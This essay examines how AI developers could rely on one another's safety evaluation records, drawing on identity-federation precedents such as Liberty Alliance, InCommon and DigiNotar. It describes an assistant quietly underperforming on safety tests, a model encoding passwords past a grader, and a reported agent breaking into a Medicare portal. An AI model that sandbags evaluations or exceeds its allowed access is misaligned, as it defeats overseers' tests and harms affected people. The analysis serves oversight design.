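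A single grade also ruled out some useful combinations. A support forum for patients may need to confirm that a returning user is the same person without knowing her name. Under separate levels, it can require a strong login but no identity check. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the current guideline, still allows a user to log in under a pseudonym.

If a circle averaged its grades, the average could hide a weak part of an evaluation record in the same way. Alder could offset a low grade for elicitation by running thousands more trials with the same weak prompts.

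One remedy is to treat a record as only as good as its weakest part, as NIST does for logins that pass through an intermediary. This rule is right for some parts of an evaluation record. If Alder tested the wrong version of the model, nothing else in the record can make up for it. If its testers could not get the model to show the dangerous ability, even an accurate grader would have had nothing to find.

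Elsewhere the rule is too harsh. The program that checked for stolen passwords in Alder's earlier test missed some leaks, but Birch knew how often it missed them and could correct for this with little effect on the result. An unknown error rate would have been much worse. How much a weak part matters also depends on the decision. Poor elicitation of biological knowledge hardly matters if Birch only wants a grader.

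The rule also treats passes and failures alike, although weak elicitation weakens the evidence from a pass more than from a failure. With a detection rate of 40%, a pass lowers the estimated danger only from 10% to 6.6%, while a failure raises it to 47%. Birch should take a failure seriously even if the test was poor, especially since Alder had no commercial reason to invent it.

Birch would do better to set a separate minimum for each part of the record that matters to its decision, and reject the record if any part falls short. It could then adjust its risk estimate for the remaining weaknesses or repair some of them itself. For example, nobody outside Alder had repeated any trials of its password test, so Birch could run 30 of its own with new files. Birch would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure if the model failed 10% of the time, but only about a 26% chance if it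 failed 1% of the time. The 30 trials could expose a badly wrong record, but they could not confirm Alder's claim that failures were rarer than 1%.

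## How the documents are checked

An airline can confirm from the signature on a travel portal's statement that the portal sent it, but not that anyone there checked the traveller's photo ID, even if the portal's published policy requires it. An evaluation record has the same weakness. According to Alder's record, two testers spent three weeks writing hidden instructions, but Birch cannot tell from the document whether they really spent that long.

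### Liberty's assessors

The Alliance put two outsiders between the identity provider and the relying party. An assessor examines the provider, and a federation operator, the body that runs the circle of trust, reads the assessor's report and decides whether to certify the provider. Cutler sets out the procedure:

1. The assessor applies for accreditation to the Alliance's expert group on identity assurance.
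2. A provider that wants a certificate picks an assessor from the accredited list and signs a contract with it.
3. The assessor checks the provider's service against the published criteria for the assurance level the provider wants, and writes a report with a recommendation.
4. The provider applies to the federation operator, naming the service and the level.
5. The federation operator certifies the provider, refuses, or asks for more information or for changes by a certain date.
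6. A provider that is refused can appeal to three people who had no part in the decision. The expert group adds a successful one to its list of certified providers.

To gain accreditation, an assessor must show that it knows the relevant standards and has expertise in login systems and security. It must be solvent and have enough money or insurance to cover the cost of wrongly recommending a provider. Nobody directly involved in its assessments may have a criminal conviction. It need only have existed for more than a month. That is a low bar, though few firms probably had a long record in this work in 2007. The expert group may inspect an assessor before accrediting it. In later years, the group may inspect it again and ask for internal audit reports and the minutes of management meetings.

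A certified provider renews its agreement every year and submits that year's audit results. At the second level and above, an independent outside party must audit the service at least every two years, and the provider's own staff may do the audits in between.

Cutler also tried to avoid repeated work. If a provider offers two services from the same building, the assessor needs to check the building's security only once. An earlier assessment under another scheme can also count if the Alliance's board decides that the assessor and its methods were adequate and the criteria were equivalent. The board may publish such decisions as guidance, and one federation may accept another's certificate. AI developers could use a similar rule. If outside evaluators had already tested Alder's model under the EU's Code of Practice, a circle of trust could accept those tests and pay an assessor only for the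 remaining work.

The procedure has some gaps. A site visit before the first certificate is optional, so an assessor could recommend a provider based on paperwork alone. The provider also chooses its assessor, and the accreditation criteria do not explain what makes an assessor independent of a client. In its first phase, the scheme covered only the organisations that vouched for users. AI developers would probably also have to check relying members, because they would receive confidential details about a competitor's model.

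### How few universities applied

InCommon, the login federation for American universities, tried self-description first and outside certification later. From 2004, every member had to fill in a template about its operating practices and publish the answers on a web page for partners to read. InCommon (2018) described this approach as "trust-through-transparency".

Relying on members' statements worked badly once the InCommon federation grew. *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation* (Barton, Bieber and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 there were about 950 member organisations running 500 identity providers. There were nearly as many statements as members, in various formats that software could not read. A website that wanted to accept logins from every university would have had to pay someone to go through hundreds of pages. Members also had little reason to keep the pages accurate,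 because the requirement was "loosely enforced", according to a draft InCommon guide.

In February 2012 InCommon launched a certification scheme with two grades, Bronze and Silver, comparable to the US government's first and second assurance levels. Members had spent five years and thousands of hours preparing it. Seven universities took part, equal to 1.4% of the 500 identity providers in 2018. Virginia Tech held both grades, and the other six, including Harvard and the University of Chicago, held Bronze. No certified university ever used its certificate for a real login to a federal agency's service, and all seven had withdrawn by May 2021.

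InCommon (2019) says it closed the programme mainly because hardly any federal services required certified logins and universities found the internal audits and paperwork too burdensome. Each side was waiting for the other to join in large numbers first. A relying party can act on this by making assurance a condition of access, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later did for its research services, using a different framework published by the international group REFEDS. InCommon reported that the NIH requirement was pushing other countries' federations to produce guidance on how to meet it.

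Meanwhile InCommon had replaced the self-published statements with the Baseline Expectations, a short list of rules for all members. Members must follow generally accepted security practices, publish a privacy policy, and keep their contact details and technical entries in the federation's directory accurate. A university must also trust its own login service enough to use it for its own systems. If a member breaks the rules, others can complain, starting informally and moving to a more formal process only if necessary. In the worst case, InCommon can remove the member's service from the directory, after which partners' software no longer recognises it.

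After 18 months of work, InCommon reported that every member met the first version. That is much better than seven certificates, but the rules also demanded much less. A computer can check whether a member has filled in its security contact, but nobody audits its security practices. Universities also have little to gain from lying about their logins.

A circle of ten AI developers would avoid one of InCommon's problems, because each member would have only nine others' documents to read. But the lack of demand could easily recur. Alder will not pay an assessor $1 million, the least that Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost, unless Birch and others refuse to rely on Alder's results without an audit. The rule about using one's own login service would be easy to adapt. Members could agree to share only results that they had used in their own decisions to release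 a model, and an assessor could confirm this from the minutes of the meetings where those decisions were made.

### DigiNotar's clean audits

Certification can also fail when everyone takes part. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A browser accepts a bank's site as genuine because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. The authority is much like an identity provider, and the browser is the relying party.

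The Dutch scheme for checking certificate issuers resembled Liberty's. A national council accredited the auditors, and an auditor had to certify a company before it could issue certificates. The auditor then investigated the whole company every three years and parts of it every year. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met European standards. The last audit report before the crisis dates from March 2011.

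On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, describes what followed. The intruder reached the protected part of the network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, but it did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. One false certificate, for Google, was still valid, and someone used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, until the certificate's contents appeared in public on 28 August.

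Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. The intruder had taken control of all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines. Since nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, all of them had to be discarded. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

DigiNotar had an independent audit every year, yet its security failures were basic. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection and insufficient logging. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), an inquiry by the Dutch government's audit service, helps explain how this could happen. Every government body involved had relied on the auditor, partly because the auditor was itself accredited. None of them paid much attention to how thorough the audits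 were, though some auditors mainly reviewed management procedures and others also tested the technology. Audits were always announced in advance. The telecoms regulator normally requested the yearly report around August, so it had not yet asked for the March report when the break-in became public.

The regulator may not have learned much from it. In Tweede Kamer's *DigiNotar* (2011), the record of a debate in the Dutch lower house, the Labour MP Pierre Heijnen said a hearing had shown that the auditor tested only against the European standards and reported only to the company.

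In March 2012, the interior minister announced changes in a letter, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2012). Auditors would have to examine the actual computer systems as well as the management procedures. They would also have to report which standards they had tested and the results; until then, they had reported only departures from the standards. Regulators would visit the companies. For certificates used by the government, companies would have to run automatic security scans every month and have someone try to break into their systems every year. The minister decided against handing the audits entirely to the government because that would threaten the scarce expertise in private firms.

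An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that Alder has a written procedure for elicitation without trying to make the model misbehave. At Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which guards against this. A circle of trust that accepted audits below that level would rely mostly on descriptions of good practice, as the Dutch government did.

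### Who checks the auditor

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had relied on DigiNotar's audits when it chose to trust the company. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla should keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Jean-Marc Desperrier replied that there were three possible explanations. A company with serious flaws might be able to pass a proper audit, in which case the criteria needed to change. Alternatively, DigiNotar might have hidden something from the auditor, or the auditor might have done a bad job. The Dutch findings fit the first explanation best but do not rule out the others.

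The participants disagreed about what an outsider could do. Schultze suggested requiring auditors to disclose more of their working documents instead of a one-page statement. Ian G, who said he had worked as an auditor, thought this would achieve little because only other auditors could judge the documents, and they had an interest in protecting their trade. Lucas Adamski replied that there were plenty of experts, and that the problem was motive because too many auditors dug just deep enough to look thorough. He proposed that Mozilla refuse an auditor's work for six months if a company the auditor had passed was then hacked, for twelve months after a second case, and permanently after a third.

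Adamski's rule would penalize lenient auditors, but it would sometimes penalize careful ones too, since a skilled attacker can defeat good security. It would suit AI even less. There are few qualified auditors, and banning one could leave several developers without any. Somebody may also discover a dangerous ability a year later, using a better elicitation method that didn't exist at the time of the audit. Schultze's proposal looks more promising for a circle of trust because the readers would be other AI developers, who could judge an account of elicitation at least as well as most auditors could. However, they would also be the people from whom Alder most wanted to hide the details.

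### The developer's interest in a good result

DigiNotar had a strong interest in keeping intruders out, though it did so badly. An AI developer's interest in thorough testing is more mixed. It has reason to want to find a danger before its customers do, but much less reason to tell a competitor about it or give an auditor the means to prove it.

The developer also decides which results to offer. Suppose Alder has five different tests for the same dangerous ability. Like the test in the earlier example, each detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and clears 95% of those that do not. Alder runs all five and shows Birch only one that the model passed. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability. If the tests err independently, about 67 of those 100 will pass at least one test (1 − 0.8^5 is about 0.67), and so will practically all of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model presented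 this way is dangerous is therefore 67/967, or about 7%. Birch, which thinks there was only one test, would estimate 2.3%.

The difference can be far larger in a single case. If Birch knew that the model had passed one test and failed the other four, it should put the probability that the model has the ability above 99%. Yet everything in the record that Alder sent could be true. If the five tests tended to be wrong in the same cases, Alder would gain less by choosing among them.

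An auditor who reads only the record cannot discover tests that were left out of it. If members registered their tests in advance, the auditor could compare the register with the developer's computing logs, which should show any unregistered runs. This would still miss informal trials, because a researcher who tries a few prompts, sees something alarming and decides against a formal test has nothing to register.

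Liberty's providers hired their own assessors, and AI developers usually do the same. An auditor who depends on Alder for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if Alder never asks for a favour. Members of a circle could instead pay into a common fund and let the federation operator assign the assessors. But if the same companies ran the federation operator, each would want strict assessors for the others and a lenient one for itself, and they might settle on lenient ones for everybody.

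### Proposals to make auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues accept that these pressures exist and think institutions can limit them. They want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods and standard terms of engagement, and they want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying for audits. They also think auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria, and widen the scope when they find a problem, rather than only confirm the results of tests the company selected. If no single firm has all the expertise, several could work together.

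They would accredit auditors through a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of how good the audits are.

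Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies had to buy audits. This may help explain their confidence that private auditors can do the job, but it is no reason to reject the proposals.

DigiNotar's auditor was accredited too, so accreditation alone would add little. The plan addresses the Dutch failures most directly by letting the auditor look beyond the company's chosen tests and by having a body that examines the audits themselves. Selective reporting is a harder problem. An auditor with deep access might find the four failed tests, but such access is still rare.

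### What auditors can see now

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the standards for work between developers and outside testers as "nascent", so what a tester may see still depends largely on each contract. They point out that companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might summarize it for the auditors, who would then have to trust the system and whoever set it up.

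Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, especially in fields such as health and defence, to give developers a stronger reason to accept them. Governments are large customers, so this could create the demand that InCommon's certificates lacked.

Auditors would need common criteria, like Liberty's, before such a rule took effect. Otherwise each auditor would have to agree with its client on what to check, and their reports would be hard to compare. An audit for a government customer also would not give other developers a right to read the findings. Still, if several large developers had auditors, the members of a circle of trust could ask for one another's audit reports instead of commissioning new ones.

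### Proof that a test ran

Technology could replace some of this trust in people. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that can run a program in a sealed area, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and can then sign a statement of what ran there. This is known as attestation. Alder could use it to show Birch that a particular test really ran on a particular model:

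1. Alder and Birch agree on the test software, including the questions and the automatic grader. An assessor can inspect the questions if Alder does not want Birch to see them.
2. Each of them computes a fingerprint of the software, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original. Alder publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights as well.
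3. Alder loads the software and the model into the sealed area, and the chip computes the fingerprints of what it has actually received.
4. The test runs. The chip signs the score together with the fingerprints, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. Birch checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected.

Birch never sees the weights, and Alder cannot change the score afterwards without invalidating the signature. If the software also numbers its runs with a counter Alder cannot reset, Birch can tell whether a score came from the first run or the twentieth. Attestation would therefore address two of Birch's earlier worries: that Alder tested a different version, and that it would have reported a pass whatever it found.

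Birch would need a further check to confirm that the model it reaches through Alder's API is the one with that fingerprint. That check would require Alder to run the product on attesting chips too. The proof also depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's physical security. Because Alder owns the machine, it can spend as long as it likes trying to extract the key. Brundage and colleagues do not expect auditors to be able to rule out tampered hardware below their highest level of assurance.

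Even a perfect attestation does not show that the test was good. If the questions are too easy or the prompts are poor, the chip will still sign a worthless pass. Attestation also cannot show whether a penalty in training taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, or whether Alder ran a harsher test on another machine without attestation. DigiNotar's equipment had a similar limitation. The company kept its signing keys in a special hardware module in a highly secured room. Fox-IT found that the intruder did not need to remove them, because a key that was switched on would sign whatever the captured server sent it, so the false certificates carried valid signatures.

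Attestation is therefore most useful for a fixed set of questions with a reliable grader. For a test like Alder's, in which people spent weeks inventing attacks, attestation can prove that the 300 trials took place and how the program scored them, but an assessor would still have to judge whether the attacks were any good.

### When AI systems help to run the tests

Developers increasingly use AI systems to write test questions, invent attacks and grade the answers. Anthropic's agents held most of the conversations in its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models. An auditor could therefore interview all of Alder's staff and still miss weak work done by a model.

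An assistant might do worse work on a safety test than on other tasks without reporting it, possibly because of its own safety training. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester has to try to get that help, and an assistant trained to avoid such requests might write weak prompts instead of refusing openly.

Suppose this cut the test's detection rate from 80% to 50%. The test would then miss 50 of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example instead of 20, and the chance that a passing model was dangerous would rise from 2.3% to about 5.5%. The record would be the same in both cases, because Alder would report in good faith that the assistant had spent three weeks on elicitation.

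An evaluation record should therefore name every AI system that helped to build, run or grade the test, with its version, since another version might do the work better or worse. Alder could also give the assistant the same kind of task with and without mentioning safety, and compare the results. Or it could plant a known weakness in a model and see whether the assistant finds it, as long as the assistant cannot tell the planted weakness from a real one. The assessor could repeat part of the elicitation with human testers or another company's model. If they got much further than Alder's assistant, Birch would know that the original pass was weak evidence, but not whether the assistant had been unable to do better or had chosen not to.

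## What happens when a model changes or a result proves wrong

An evaluation record can be accurate when a developer issues it and out of date a month later. Alder might retrain its model, or someone might find a mistake in the test. Birch would then be relying on a result that Alder no longer believed, and would have no reason to recheck it unless someone told Birch.

### Liberty's rules for change

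A certified identity provider had to give its assessor, the federation operator and the Alliance's expert group 60 days' notice of any planned material change that might lower its assurance level. It had to report unplanned changes of this kind immediately (Cutler). The expert group then consulted the assessor and decided whether to require a re-assessment, which needed to cover only what had changed. For example, if a travel portal began accepting scans of photo IDs instead of checking them in person, an assessor would re-examine its identity checks but not the security of its building. The provider also had to renew its certificate each year, guaranteeing that it still met the criteria, or the certificate lapsed.

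The rules for individual credentials set shorter deadlines, since a thief can use a stolen password within minutes. After a valid request to revoke a credential, a provider had to update its published status within 72 hours at the second assurance level and within 24 hours at the top two levels. Relying parties could check the status through an automated service, which had to be available 95% of the time. A login statement at the second level expired after 12 hours.

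AI developers could adapt each of these rules.

| Liberty's rule | Possible rule for safety results |
|---|---|
| 60 days' notice of a planned change that may lower the assurance level | Alder announces an update in advance and lists the results it may affect. |
| Immediate notice of an unplanned change | Alder reports a grading error, a leaked test or a serious incident as soon as it learns of it. |
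| Re-assessment of the changed parts only | Alder repeats the tests that the update could affect. |
| Annual renewal | Alder confirms on a fixed date that the result's conditions still hold. |
| Revocation within 24 or 72 hours | The federation operator marks a result as suspended or withdrawn within a day. |
| Automated status checks | Birch's software looks up the result's status every day. |

Cutler's notice rule did not require the provider to tell relying parties. An airline had little need for a warning, because it received a fresh statement at every login and the portal could not vouch for a revoked credential. But Birch would read Alder's record once and then build a product on it, so it would need a direct warning. The federation operator would therefore have to keep a list of who relied on which result.

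### Results that lapse

Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every audit finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition no longer held, the finding would automatically be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and carry out extra reviews after a release or an incident. Software would monitor the API continuously.

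Aviation has a strict version of this rule. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a change invalidates an approval under the DO-330 standard unless the applicant demonstrates that the approval still holds. This puts the work on the party that knows what has changed, which in the AI case would be Alder.

A strict rule could also lead to constant retesting. One practitioner consulted for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessing a system after every minor change, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register of which evidence is still valid, so that developers do not have to keep rerunning every test.

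Members of a circle could agree in advance on the events that suspend a result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks evaluators to name such triggers. A list for Alder's password test might look like this.

| Event | Why the result may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model may have new abilities or habits, even in areas the training did not target. | Run new trials, with the same files if they are still secret. |
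| New tools | A model with email has more ways to leak a password. | Test the new tools. |
| Altered safeguards | A new filter may block more attacks, or fewer. | Repeat the tests that had safeguards on. |
| Better elicitation | The model is the same, but the old test may have missed something. | Repeat the tests it passed, using the new method. |
| A leaked test | Later versions may have trained on the answers. | Write new questions before the next test. |
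| A serious incident | The model did something the test suggested it would not do. | Find out why the test missed it. |

Monitoring Alder's systems would reveal new training, tools or safeguards, but not that a researcher elsewhere had found a better way to attack the model, so someone in the circle would also have to follow the research.

### Whether 60 days' notice can work

Alder usually could not know 60 days ahead whether an update would make its model less safe, because it would find out by testing the finished model, perhaps shortly before release. Applied strictly, Liberty's rule would delay many updates by two months, including some that fixed a safety problem. Counting the 60 days from the new version's release might work better. If Alder kept the old version available for that long, Birch could test the new one before switching.

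Some developers' policies come close to this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared the public documents of five model providers and a hosting platform. These companies promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. Anthropic promises 60 days, while OpenAI and Mistral promise six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months. That would still satisfy a 60-day rule. But no provider's contract guarantees a stable model, and the companies can edit the documents that contain these promises.

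Birch could also miss a change that didn't affect the model's name. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so developers who kept using the old name received a different model. In July Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights. OpenAI warns that changes to its infrastructure, which happen a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. Facchini found that providers disclosed model replacements on their websites but not in the model's responses, and recommends that every response identify the version that produced it, which would let Birch's software detect a new version without waiting for a notice.

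Facchini also tested how long a measurement lasts, by asking models to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2026, gpt-5.6-sol favoured founders from elite universities by 0.34 standard deviations. Five weeks later, the figure under the same model name was 0.17, and no published document explains the drop. But all 16 runs of the test, across five providers, favoured these founders. The study measured bias rather than dangerous abilities, but if safety results behave similarly, Birch could expect a weakness in one version of Alder's model to persist in the next, though it should not expect the failure rate to stay the same.

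Current rules require new documentation after some updates, but not 60 days' warning to other developers. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a substantially modified version of a frontier model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The EU's Code of Practice treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life, and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. The Code allows six months for replacing a reference model, which would be too long for Birch to keep relying on a failed password test.

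### The life of one result

Suppose that Alder registers the record of its password test with the federation operator on 16 March. The model, Alder 3, leaked nothing in 300 trials. Birch relies on the result for its coding assistant, and another fictional developer, Cedar, relies on it for a similar assistant that it sells to banks. Both tell the operator that they are relying on the result.

On 11 May, Alder announces that it will train the model further and release an update on 1 June. The operator adds a note that the record covers only the March version. Alder keeps that version running until the end of August, so Birch can stay on it for now, but Cedar wants the update.

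Alder's test files are still secret and its grading program has not changed, so Alder reuses the program and draws new files from the same collection. It runs 100 trials on the update and finds no leaks. This rules out only failure rates above about 3%, while the original test ruled out rates above 1%, so Cedar asks for 200 more trials. These also show no leaks, and on 9 June the operator lists the new result as valid.

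On 20 July, an engineer at Cedar notices a strange string of characters in a customer's outgoing traffic. It is the customer's password, which the model had encoded before sending. Alder's program had searched only for unencoded passwords. All 50 leaks that Alder planted to check the program were also unencoded, so the check could not have exposed the problem. Cedar tells Alder and the operator the same day. The operator suspends both results, since the same program graded them, and warns Birch.

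Alder has kept the traffic from all 600 trials. It checks the traffic again with a corrected program and finds 9 encoded passwords in the March trials and 14 in the later ones, for failure rates of 3% and nearly 5%. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but both rates are far above those Alder had reported, so it withdraws both results.

| Who | Who tells them | What they must do |
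|---|---|---|
| Alder | Cedar | Correct the program, grade the stored traffic again and check every other result that used the program. |
| Federation operator | Cedar | Change the status of both results and warn every developer that relied on either. |
| The outside firm that read Alder's transcripts | Alder | Find out why it missed the encoded passwords and review its other work for the same mistake. |
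| Birch | The operator | Search its customers' traffic for encoded passwords, warn anyone affected and decide whether to switch on Alder's filter for hidden instructions. |
| Cedar | Its own engineer | Do the same for its own customers, and test its product again once Alder has a working grader. |

The June update did not make the March result wrong, so Birch could keep using the old version and Cedar needed new evidence only for the new one. The grading error was more serious because it meant the March result had been wrong from the start. Birch and Cedar therefore have to reconsider every decision they based on it, as well as what they do next. At a 3% failure rate, Birch's customers could lose three times as many passwords as Birch had expected in the worst case.

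### Late notice of the Medicare breach

Cedar noticed the leak quickly and knew whom to tell, but a real incident in 2026 went much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards on public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

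OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thought OpenAI had taken too long.

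OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. But Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, so other attackers could probably have used it throughout the Australian winter. An earlier warning would have let the agency fix it sooner.

A rule requiring immediate notice would have removed the 29-day delay, but probably not the delay before it, because OpenAI first had to find the breach in its own records. A developer needs better monitoring to shorten that earlier delay. The remedy for the last nine days is simpler. Each member of a circle could name a contact who must confirm receipt of a warning.

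SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning two weeks earlier. However, the law requires developers to report to a state office, not to the victim or other developers. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so a breach with little direct damage might not count. A circle of trust should cover such cases, because a near miss can show that a test result was wrong even if nobody was hurt.

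Birch would still have to work out what an incident like this meant for its own product. The OpenAI agent lacked the safeguards of public models, so its behaviour would not necessarily contradict a test run with those safeguards on. Birch could reasonably stop relying on such a test until the developer explained the difference.

### When everyone relies on the same test

Birch and Cedar made the same mistake because they relied on the same grading program. When more developers share a result, an error in it can affect more of them at once.

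Suppose a test misses a certain danger 20% of the time. If five developers all rely on that test, all five miss the danger 20% of the time. If each runs its own test with the same miss rate, and the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

A developer that looks only at its own test still has a 20% chance of missing the danger. When five developers test independently, at least one finds the danger 99.97% of the time, but the others learn of it only if that developer shares its result.

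Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. Testers read the same research and use some of the same prompts, and a model that hides an ability from one tester may hide it from all. Suppose 10% of dangerous models would escape every test of a certain kind, and each test independently misses one in nine of the rest. A single test still misses 20% overall, but adding tests now helps much less.

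| Number of tests | All miss, if the tests are identical | All miss, if they share half their misses | All miss, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 11.1% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 10.0% | 0.03% |

In the middle case, a second test removes almost half the risk, but a fifth test removes practically none. A circle would do better to pay for one or two tests that work differently than for five similar ones.

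Using AI systems from different companies may not make tests different enough, because the systems can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five AI-written versions of a program improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

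None of these studies measured safety tests directly, but they matter because developers use AI systems to write attacks and grade answers. If Birch repeated Alder's password test with another company's model as the grader, that model might also overlook an encoded password. Counting every connection to the attacker's address, whatever it contained, would have been a simpler and more independent check. Birch could have caught the encoded passwords that way in its first few hundred trials.

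## Contracts, liability and competition law

Withdrawing Alder's test results would not compensate the customers whose passwords had leaked. Birch might expect Alder to pay because Alder's test was wrong. Alder might answer that Birch had chosen to rely on it. Liberty's members could have the same dispute whenever a portal misidentified a user, and the Alliance's technical standards could not settle it.

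### Why technical standards were not enough

In July 2003 Michael Barrett, an American Express executive who headed the Alliance's management board, said its early work had focused on technical requirements. The business guidelines that the Alliance published that month turned to what companies had to settle among themselves. Cover Pages (2003) gives the four requirements:

- **Mutual confidence:** partners satisfy themselves that the other side meets minimum standards.
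- **Risk management:** partners guard against losses from identity fraud, exposed personal information and insecure processes.
- **Liability assessment:** partners decide who will bear which losses, under what circumstances, and how they will resolve disputes.
- **Compliance:** partners agree on standards, policies and procedures, including local privacy requirements, and on how to enforce them.

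An evaluation record and an assessor could give Birch some confidence in Alder's test, and Birch could reduce its risk by monitoring its own product. But it would need a contract to address liability and compliance. *Trust Framework* (2011), a draft by an American Bar Association task force, compares a federation's technical rules to specifications attached to a contract. Two companies could follow the specifications without signing anything, but the contract makes them enforceable.

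Lawyers therefore became involved early. In Microsoft's *Comment on ADFS Liability*, an engineer who had worked on the company's directory software for five years describes meeting Microsoft's attorneys within a week of starting a federation project. Internet News' *Lessons Learned With Federated ID* reports that many companies avoided the difficulty by using federated login only internally or with established partners. In *Liability and Federated Identity*, Benson (2003) thought existing contracts were enough for small circles. She was struck by how many people assumed that larger circles would need a financial guarantee from the identity provider: "if I'm wrong, I pay you".

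The Alliance released its Contractual Framework Outline for Circles of Trust in March 2007 (Dark Reading, *Liberty Alliance Unveils Framework*, 2007). The outline explained why members needed contracts, gave their lawyers common terms and described three ways to organise a circle. In iTnews' *Liberty Alliance intros legal framework for ID management*, the analyst Bob Blakley said companies already knew how to gain confidence in partners and the technology was ready, but they still needed confidence in the agreements. He called the outline a starting point, so members still had to negotiate the difficult terms themselves.

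### Three ways to organise a circle

The table gives the three models as Kantara Initiative's *DG-BCTF Cooperation Models for Trust Federations (draft)* describes them, with a possible AI version of each.

| Model | Who sets the rules | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One founder, which signs a separate contract with each member | A large developer sets the terms for companies that build on its models. |
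| Consortium | A few founders, which share one contract | Three large developers agree on the rules and then admit others. |
| Collaborative | A joint body in which members have some proportional representation | Developers of all sizes elect the board of a federation operator. |

Any of these would reduce the number of contracts. Ten developers would need 45 contracts if each signed one with every other, nine if a single founder signed one with each of the rest, and ten if each signed one with a joint body.

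Rivals would be unlikely to accept a single founder. Alder would not want its largest competitor to decide which tests were good enough, much as Bank of America had not wanted Microsoft between itself and its customers. A consortium would solve this problem for its founders but not for later members. The Kantara draft classes both models as "unilateral" because one participant, or a small fraction of the participants, governs everyone else.

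A joint body would suit rivals best, and there are precedents. The ABA task force lists IdenTrust for finance, SAFE-BioPharma for drug companies and CertiPath for aerospace. Members would still have to agree on how to allocate votes. If votes depended on revenue, the largest developers would write the rules, but if each member had one vote, small companies could impose expensive tests that they would never have to run.

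Liberty's rule for amendments would be a poor model. Its expert group could change the business rules by notifying members, and it treated any written objection made within 30 days as notice that the member was leaving (Cutler gives the rule in full). Among competing developers, whoever controlled the rules could use this to force out a rival.

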